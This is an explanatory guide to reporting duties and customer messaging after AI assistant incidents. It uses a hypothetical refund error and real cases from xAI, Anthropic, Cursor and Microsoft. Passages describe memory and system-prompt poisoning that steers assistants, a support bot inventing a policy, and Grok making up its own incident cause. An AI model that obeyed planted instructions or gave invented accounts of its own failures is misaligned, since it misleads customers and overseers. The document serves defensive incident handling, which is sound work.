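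Sleeper memory poisoning, as Pulipaka and colleagues called it, is the hardest of these to classify. The stronger reading is that it is a breach, at least where the assistant's safeguards should have stopped it, because the company has a duty to protect personal data from unlawful alteration and an outsider altered it. The counterargument is that security held, since nobody broke into an account and the assistant saved the note as designed.

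An isolated model error can still violate the GDPR. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and a customer can ask the company to correct a false note about her. Neither duty has the reporting deadline that applies to data breaches.

Under Article 33, the company that controls the data must notify the data protection authority of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people concerned without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A false note that a customer prefers store credit would probably require neither notification, while a false note that a patient has no allergies might require both. The company must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

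The EU may relax these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organisations notify authorities only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, as Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR* explains. It also proposed a single EU portal for reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a position that keeps the higher threshold and extends the deadline to 96 hours, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Council would replace the proposed EU portal with one in each country.

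These changes are not yet law. The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that negotiations would begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The 72-hour deadline and the present reporting threshold therefore still apply to responders. If the proposal passes, companies would no longer have to tell the authority about many minor alterations to stored memories, but they would still have to report a dangerous medical note.

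### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. A false refund date would not meet this test, and a shop's support assistant would not normally be a high-risk system.

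The duty to report under Article 73 depends more on the harm than on whether an attacker caused it. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a copy of its draft guidelines on serious incidents, lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions. If a triage system sent a dying patient home because of false information in its context, the provider would have to report the death whether an attacker or a nurse had entered the information.

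The judgement can still change the reporting deadline. Providers generally have 15 days, but 10 after a death and two after a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A widespread infringement involves harm to people's collective interests in several EU countries. If a recruitment tool unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her age, the provider might have 15 days to report it. If the provider then finds that a contaminated instruction is causing the tool to reject older applicants in several EU countries, it might have only two.

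Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Wiping the memory first could destroy the evidence and break the law.

These duties have had little effect so far because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The Council adopted the change on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products (De Smedt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI*). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its reporting duty should in practice start on the same dates.

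The Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. An assistant that runs only on a shop's website is probably outside the Act, while one built into a phone app may fall within it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The Act counts any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit as a vulnerability, which is broad enough to cover an assistant's tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document. A random wrong answer doesn't meet either test for reporting, but if an attacker used a flaw in a vendor's app to write false notes into the assistant's saved memory of its users, the vendor would probably have to report it.

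### What the provider owes and what the retailer owes

When an assistant goes wrong, the company that made the model, the vendor that built the assistant and the business that uses it may each have a legal duty to report it, so the same event can require several reports or none.

Under the GDPR, the retailer is normally the controller, because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. A vendor that stores the assistant's memory for the retailer is its processor. If the vendor discovers a breach, it must tell the retailer without undue delay, even if it considers the risk small. The retailer then decides whether to notify the authority.

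The AI Act's main reporting duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or puts its name on it. A business that uses the system (a "deployer") must immediately inform the provider of a serious incident, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty took effect in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. A contaminated article in one shop's knowledge base would not normally concern the model's maker, but a service-wide fault that caused serious harm might.

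Under DORA, the bank remains responsible even when a vendor runs the assistant. A bank may pay another company to submit its reports, and the DORA reporting templates on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, identify that company to the authorities. The bank's contracts with technology suppliers must also require them to help with an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand.

Contracts can create duties where no statute does. A vendor may promise to notify clients of a "security incident" within a set number of hours. If the contract defines this as unauthorised access, the vendor must tell the retailer about an intruder but not about a software fault that gives thousands of customers the wrong date. The retailer can ask for a wider clause covering any fault that changes answers across many conversations and any false text found in a shared data store. It should also check what notice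 it has promised others, such as the traders on its website and its cyber insurer, because late notice may put an insurance claim at risk.

### When the clock starts

Each law has its own starting point, so one investigation may have several deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Digital businesses and other organisations under the directive | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report a month after that notification |
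| DORA | Financial companies | Awareness of the incident and its classification as major | 4 hours after classification and no later than 24 hours after awareness | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first; final report within a month of the latest intermediate one |
| GDPR | The company that controls the data | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Further details in stages |
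| SEC rule | Companies listed in the US | Deciding that an incident is material | 4 business days | Amendment within 4 business days of obtaining missing information |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, or sooner once a causal link is reasonably likely | Complete report after an initial one |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability, or a month after the notification for an incident |

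A complaint alone doesn't usually start the reporting period. Under the European Commission's NIS2 rules, a company that learns of a suspicious event must assess it promptly. The period starts when the company becomes aware of a significant incident, meaning it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that one has occurred. European data protection authorities use a similar test for the GDPR.

No percentage defines reasonable certainty. After a second complaint, the retailer's 47 per cent probability of contamination justified withdrawing the article but probably wouldn't amount to reasonable certainty. The retailer also couldn't stop investigating at that point to keep the reporting period from starting, since a regulator could ask why it didn't carry out an obvious check.

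Staff may reach reasonable certainty on the legal question while the technical verdict is still undetermined. Suppose an intruder changed 50 customers' memory entries, but the retailer has lost the logs that would show whether the assistant used them. Staff can't tell whether those entries caused any wrong answers, but they know that someone altered personal data, so the GDPR reporting period has started. Under NIS2, once an online marketplace knows that someone has compromised its data, it needs only to suspect malice and doesn't have to identify the culprit.

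Missing logs can create a duty to report. Under the NIS2 rules, a company that can't count the affected users must use its estimate of the possible maximum. With a retrieval log, the retailer can say that the article reached no more than 1,200 people, well below its 2,500-user threshold. Without one, the maximum might be everyone who used the assistant during the two weeks, possibly many thousands. Under the European Commission's DORA rules, financial companies must instead estimate from data for comparable periods, so a bank without the log might arrive at a much lower number.

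Under DORA's reporting deadlines, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), a financial company that classifies an incident as major more than 24 hours after learning of it must send its first report within four hours of classifying it. If a bank learned of an error at 15:00 on 17 March and found at 10:00 on 20 March that it met the thresholds, the report would be due at 14:00 that day. A company that can't meet a deadline must tell the authority before it passes and explain why.

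In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of work, the AI engineers run the technical investigation and only keep legal staff informed. A bank would do better to involve legal staff in deciding whether errors share a cause, because that decision may start the four-hour reporting period, which leaves little time to find a lawyer.

A company doesn't have to settle the cause of an incident before filing an early report. Under DORA, the first report describes the incident and how the company discovered it, and gives its origin only if known, while the root cause goes in the final report. The DORA templates also let the company correct earlier information or reclassify a major incident as non-major. The GDPR allows a company to supply details in stages, and European data protection authorities have said it faces no penalty for reporting a suspected breach that turns out not to be one. A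 retailer can therefore write "cause under investigation; possible unauthorised edit" without committing itself to either an isolated AI error or contaminated context.

The SEC's process leaves less room for error because the first report is public. After discovering an incident, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material, and can't postpone the decision just because some facts are missing. SEC staff have suggested that companies disclosing an incident before making that decision use a different section of the form, so that investors don't assume the incident is material.

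A cautious early report to EU regulators usually has few drawbacks and can be corrected. The main argument against reporting every suspicion is that it makes work for staff who are still trying to stop the harm and for authorities who must read reports of problems that don't exist. A company can reasonably wait for the results of a two-hour test, but not for a month-long search that is unlikely to change whether it must report.

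### The refund error as a mistake and as an intrusion

Suppose again that the retailer lets other traders sell on its site, which has 50,000 users in the EU, and that its shares trade in the US. The altered article misled roughly 276 customers, at a cost of £40 each, or about £11,000 in total. In the first version of the case, an editor pasted the terms of a holiday promotion into the article. In the second, an intruder used her stolen password to alter it.

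| Duty | Editing mistake | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 report | No; at most 1,200 users affected and a small loss | Yes, because the retailer suspects malice, whatever the number of users |
| GDPR notification | No; the article held no personal data | Depends on whether the account gave access to customers' data, and on the risk to them |
| SEC disclosure | Probably not a cybersecurity incident | An incident, but not material unless the intruder did much more |
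| DORA report | No; the retailer isn't a financial company | No, for the same reason |
| AI Act report | No; not a high-risk system and no serious harm | No, for the same reasons |
| Cyber Resilience Act report | No | Not for a stolen password alone; the software's manufacturer may have to report if the intruder exploited a flaw in it |
| Notice under contract | Only if a clause covers wrong answers or data errors | Likely, if a clause covers unauthorised access |

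The intrusion changes what the retailer must tell the authorities and its business partners. The retailer owes the customers the same as buyers in both versions, because they received the same false promise.

The retailer's GDPR duties take the most work to determine. If the stolen account could edit only help articles, the intruder may have seen no customer data. If it could also open conversation logs or memory entries, the retailer has to find out what the intruder read or changed. The assistant may also have saved false notes about 40 customers after reading the altered article. If no intruder was involved, these notes are inaccurate personal data that the retailer should correct. If an intruder's edit led to them, they arguably result from a breach of security. The risk from a wrong return date is low, so the retailer would probably only have to record the breach.

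The retailer's judgement may also change. Suppose the revision history shows that the edit came from the editor's account. Staff assume she made a mistake and correct the article on 17 March without reporting anything. On 2 April she returns from leave and says she never touched it. By 11:00 that day, staff confirm from login records that someone else used her account. The retailer is now reasonably certain of an intrusion, so its NIS2 early warning is due by 11:00 on 3 April and the fuller notification by 11:00 on 5 April. If the intruder also read customers' conversations and put those customers at risk, the GDPR notification is due on 5 April too. The regulator may then ask why nobody phoned the editor in March.

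## What to tell customers

Customers need to know about the refund error even if no law requires the retailer to notify anyone. A customer who believes she has 90 days to return a coat may keep it past the actual deadline. The information the retailer can truthfully give her changes as the investigation goes on.

### What a message needs under each verdict

Whatever the cause, the message should start with the correction: the assistant promised 90 days, the correct period is 30, and the retailer will (or won't) honour the longer one. A manager has to decide whether to honour it before the message goes out, because a customer who learns only that her date was wrong will write back to ask about her refund.

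For an isolated error, only the customer in that conversation needs the correction. The retailer should also tell her what it checked, for instance "We read 300 other answers about refunds from the same two weeks and found no other customer who received this date." This is more useful than calling the error "isolated", because she can see how far the check went. The retailer shouldn't promise that the mistake will never happen again, since the assistant will still make errors at its usual rate.

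Contaminated context calls for a longer message, with:

- the dates between which the assistant could have used the false text, including any days when a cache still supplied it;
- who was exposed to it;
- which answers or actions the customer should recheck, such as a return that the assistant booked for her;
- what staff have corrected or removed;
- whether she has to inspect or delete anything herself.

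The retailer can correct its own notes about customers, so the customers have nothing to delete. A company that runs a personal assistant may have to ask its users to check their own memories. In its work on planted marketing notes, Microsoft (2026) tells Copilot users exactly where in the settings to find their saved memories, so they can delete single entries or turn the feature off. Besides these directions, a message should give the subject of the false entry and the dates when the assistant could have saved it, and ask the user to take a screenshot before deleting it. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This check is weaker, because a model's explanation often supports its answer even when the answer came from a distorted record.

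After a service-wide fault, users need to know the dates, the products or models involved, and the symptoms. They also need to know that their stored memories weren't the cause, because otherwise some will delete useful ones.

When the cause is undetermined, the company should separate what it knows from what it is still testing and say when it will give the next update. Microsoft also advises responders to separate facts from suspicions, and to explain how they are following up on both. It argues that people can tolerate problems but not uncertainty about whether anyone is in control. The update should go out on time even if nothing has changed. If the logs needed to determine the cause no longer exist, the company should tell customers so, and tell them about any restrictions that will stay in place.

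### Three messages about the refund error

The messages below are invented, for a retailer that has decided to honour any date the assistant gave. The retailer sends the first on 17 March to the customer who complained.

> You told us today that our support assistant promised you 90 days to return your coat. We have read the conversation, and it did. Our returns period is 30 days, so the answer was wrong, but we will accept your return until the date it gave you. We do not yet know what caused the mistake or whether other customers received the same answer. We have withdrawn one help article while we test it. We will write to you again by 5 pm on 19 March.

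Staff can support every sentence in the message to customers with the chat log, the returns policy, a manager's decision or their own record of what they withdrew. They shouldn't name the article as the cause yet. Even after a second complaint, they would put the probability of contamination at 47 per cent, so blaming stored text would be about as likely to be wrong as right.

They can't call it "an isolated incident" either, because that is a claim about all the other customers' conversations, and on 17 March nobody has read them. "We have no evidence that anyone else was affected" would be true but misleading, since most readers would assume someone had looked.

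By 19 March, staff have found the altered article in the logged prompt, dated the edit from the revision history and confirmed through replays that the article causes the error. They write to the first customer again and post this notice on the returns page and in the chat window:

> Between 3 and 17 March, our support assistant may have told you that you have 90 days to return a purchase. The correct period is 30 days. The mistake came from a help article that gave the wrong figure. We withdrew the article on 17 March. If the assistant gave you a later date, we will accept your return until then. We are checking past conversations and will write to every affected customer we can identify. We will post another update here by 5 pm on 26 March.

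The retailer can now name the article but cannot explain how the wrong figure got into it. In the version of the case where the editor returns from leave on 2 April and denies making the change, the retailer would have had to publicly retract a notice blaming "an editing mistake" two weeks after issuing it.

Staff then read all 1,200 conversations in which the assistant had retrieved the article. Suppose they find the 276 wrong answers that their sample predicted, plus the 25 that came from saved copies. Each customer they can identify gets a message with her own dates:

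> On 9 March, our support assistant told you that you could return your purchase until 7 June. Under our policy, the last day was 8 April. We will accept your return until 7 June, and you do not need to do anything to keep that date. The assistant had used a help article that contained the wrong figure. We have corrected the article and the note about your return date in your customer record. If the assistant also arranged a return or refund for you, please check the dates in your confirmation email. We found this mistake in 301 conversations. We searched the others and found no more, although a search can miss unusual wording.

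The table shows when the evidence permits some of the sentences a company might want to use.

| Sentence | First day | After the replay | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The assistant gave you the wrong returns period" | Yes, once staff have read the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| "A help article caused the mistake" | No | Yes, because the log shows that the article was in the context | Yes |
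| "Other customers may have received the same answer" | Yes | Yes | Staff can give the number they found |
| "This was an isolated incident" | No; nobody has checked other conversations | No; the article could have misled others | No; it is false |
| "An employee made a mistake" or "An intruder changed the article" | No | No | Only with evidence of who made the edit |
| "We have fixed the problem" | No | No; staff have only withdrawn the article | Only after the cleaned assistant passes its tests |

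The Coalition for Secure AI recommends preparing approved message templates before an incident. A template should leave the cause and scope blank, because a phrase such as "a small number of customers" will go out before anyone has counted. In the Coalition's sample division of work, communications staff write external messages, legal staff are accountable for them, and AI engineers only receive a copy. But an engineer should approve any sentence about the cause or the repair, because the lawyers can't tell from the draft whether the cache still holds the old answer.

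### Anthropic's account of a service-wide fault

Anthropic reported in stages the faults that degraded its models in August and September 2025, and each report covered more than the one before. According to the programmer Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, the company first reported bugs that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. On 9 September, it reported two more bugs in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of dated notices on its status page. One had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests since 5 August, and the other had affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4.

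The company promised an update by the end of that week. On 12 September it posted one that added Opus 3 to the affected models, and it promised a technical account for the following week. It published that account on 17 September. The early accounts were incomplete, but customers always knew when to expect more.

The final account named three causes. Some requests had gone to the wrong type of server, a misconfiguration had put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and a fault in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips could drop the most likely next word from consideration. Anthropic counted affected requests only for the first cause, and gave dates and models for the other two. It also admitted that it had never reproduced the third fault on Sonnet 4, but had reversed the change there as a precaution.

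Saying that "a small percentage" of requests were affected gave users a poor idea of their own risk. An average over all of Anthropic's traffic would also have misled them, because the risk differed between services. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to a wrong server, since even a rare fault is more likely to affect people the more messages they send. The risk was lower for customers who reached the model through other companies' cloud services, where the share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

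The retailer has the same choice of figures. Its 276 wrong answers are 0.7 per cent of all 40,000 interactions but 23 per cent of those that included the article. For someone who asked about refunds, the first figure is falsely reassuring.

The company should also have used the word "resolved" more carefully. Its 9 September notice described the wrong-server problem as resolved and a fix as rolled out. According to the later account, the company deployed the fix on 4 September but only finished rolling it out to its own platform by 16 September and to Amazon's by 18 September. A customer who read the notice and saw bad answers on 10 September might have looked for a fault in her own prompts or stored documents.

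### xAI's two altered instructions

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. This was contaminated context, because a standing instruction can reach every conversation.

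xAI's statement gave a start time but left out the end time, the number of affected replies, the topic, and the name of the person who made the change. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, check prompt changes more strictly, and have a team monitor answers around the clock. Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI didn't clarify whether the same change was responsible. xAI could have answered this without identifying anyone by listing the subjects the altered prompt covered.

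When a user asked Grok about the incident, its reply blamed a "rogue employee", which was more than xAI had confirmed. Operators should either stop an assistant from explaining its own incident or give it the approved statement, because customers may mistake an invented explanation for the company's account.

Grok produced antisemitic posts two months later, and this time the explanation changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, told one user on 9 July that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts". His explanation pointed to hostile messages, whose effect would normally end with the conversation. The company later traced the behaviour to a software update on the night of 7 July, which had brought outdated instructions into use, including one to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering.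 In the second account, the faulty context was persistent and could spoil any number of replies.

xAI measured the scope in time. The broadcaster KION reports the company's figure of 16 hours, which tells users when to be suspicious but not how many replies were bad. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI called the episode an isolated incident. The company may have meant that it was unlikely to recur. But to a customer the phrase suggests one bad answer, and a faulty instruction had been active for most of a day. A company that means "we don't expect this to happen again" should use those words and give its reasons.

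### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, were being logged out when they switched between computers. The first explanation came in an email from the support bot, signed "Sam", which described one device per subscription as "a core security feature", according to eWeek. Fortune reports that users were cancelling their subscriptions as the story spread.

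Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes the correction that co-founder Michael Truell posted on Reddit: "We have no such policy." He told users that they could use several machines, attributed the false answer to an AI support bot and apologised. He also said the company had changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether the change had caused the logouts.

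Truell corrected the false rule without waiting to find out why people were losing their sessions, and treated the two as separate questions. In his Reddit post, he didn't say how many customers had received the false rule or whether a stored text had misled the bot. News reports called the error a hallucination but differed on how many people it reached. eWeek describes one user receiving the email, while Fortune writes of customers in the plural. If several people independently received the same invented rule, a shared cause is more likely, and the company would have needed to search its other support emails before calling the error isolated.

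### Cases from 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic explained another run of complaints, this time about its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make answers faster. It explained this to users in the product at the time, and reversed it on 7 April after they objected.
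- On 26 March it released a feature to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so the assistant forgot why it had made earlier choices. The company fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. A later test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

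The length limit resembles contaminated context because it was standing text that made many answers worse. But it was neither false nor hostile, so it and the other two changes are better classed as a service-wide fault. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

Anthropic gave dates and model names but not the number of affected users. It did tell programmers who used its models directly, through the API, that they were unaffected, so they didn't need to search their own systems. It also reset usage limits for all subscribers, so it didn't have to work out who had been affected. That is a sensible remedy for wasted time, but it wouldn't be enough if an AI had given customers false refund dates, because each customer would need to know that her own date was wrong. The post included no advice on rechecking code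 written during the affected weeks, although the dates would help a programmer decide what to review.

The clearest 2026 case involving memory is Microsoft's discovery of links containing instructions for assistants to remember a company as a trusted source. Microsoft was reporting other companies' behaviour, not notifying victims of an incident. The report's figures are for attempts, so a user can't tell from them whether her assistant stored such a note. The instructions for checking saved memories are therefore more useful to her.

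### Early notice and accuracy

Waiting for the full search would make the retailer's message more accurate, but some customers can't wait that long. Suppose a customer bought a coat on 20 February and asked the assistant about returns on 5 March. Her real deadline is 22 March. If the retailer doesn't intend to honour the longer period, a notice on 19 March leaves her three days to return the coat, and one on 26 March comes too late. A company running a medicines assistant should send the correction as soon as it knows an answer was dangerous.

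A company that names the wrong cause in an early notice will have to retract it, as Musk's remark about Grok shows. Customers who receive several false warnings may ignore the next one. These are good reasons to keep guesses about the cause and scope out of an early message, but they don't justify delaying the correction. The retailer knows on the first day that its returns period is 30 days, whatever the replays later show.

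A short delay in publishing is reasonable if an intruder may still have access. Staff can block the account and copy its login records, which should take hours rather than weeks, before publishing anything that would warn the intruder. Meanwhile, they can still confirm to the customer who complained about her date that it was wrong.

### How much to reveal about an attack

Customers need to know the dates, the subject of the false text and what to check. They don't need the exact wording an attacker used, the route it took into the memory or the gaps in the company's logs, which could help someone repeat the attack. Once staff have closed the route, they can describe it in more detail. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends sharing anonymised descriptions of attackers' methods with other defenders.

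In its report, Microsoft printed several of the marketing prompts with the companies' names removed, named a free tool for making such prompts, and included searches that security teams could run on their own email. The report probably gave imitators little that was new, since anyone could already download the tool, and defenders could use the searches the same day. But because Microsoft left out the names, a user can't tell whether she clicked a button belonging to one of the companies it found.

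Publishing an assistant's instructions lets outsiders check a company's account of an incident, but only if the published copy is complete. After the May incident, xAI began posting Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Its explanation of the July incident quoted a line from the faulty prompt, but Willison found that the line was missing from the history of the published prompts. He recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. By November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) described xAI as regularly releasing the full text.

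### Who needs a personal message

A company should write individually to any customer it can identify who meets one of three conditions: they received a wrong answer and might still act on it, the company has changed their records, or they have to do something themselves, such as delete a memory entry. The customers in the retailer's 301 conversations meet the first condition.

Assuming one conversation per customer, the other 924 customers whose conversations included the article received no wrong date and don't need a message. But staff know this only because they read every conversation, which took more than 30 hours. A company that can't wait that long can write to every customer who was exposed and ask them to check what the assistant told them. This is the better choice when a wrong answer could injure someone, even though most recipients will have nothing to correct.

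A public notice is enough when the harm was slight and individuals have nothing to correct. It is also the only option for people the company can't identify, such as visitors who used the retailer's chat window without logging in. The notice should appear in the chat window and on the returns page, where they will see it if they come back. If the assistant posted its answers publicly, as Grok did, people other than the one who asked may have read them, so the company should also put the correction beside the original posts.

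A vendor that runs assistants for many shops should notify each affected shop directly and provide the session numbers, since only the shop may be able to identify the customers. It should also tell the other shops that they were unaffected. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) reported that a security incident had potentially affected some of the company's consumer users but not its current business customers, whose systems ran separately. A vendor can make a similar statement if it keeps each shop's documents separate and has checked that the false text didn't spread between them.

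The retailer should keep its notices out of the knowledge base. They contain the words "90 days" and "returns", so the assistant could retrieve one and repeat the wrong figure to another customer.
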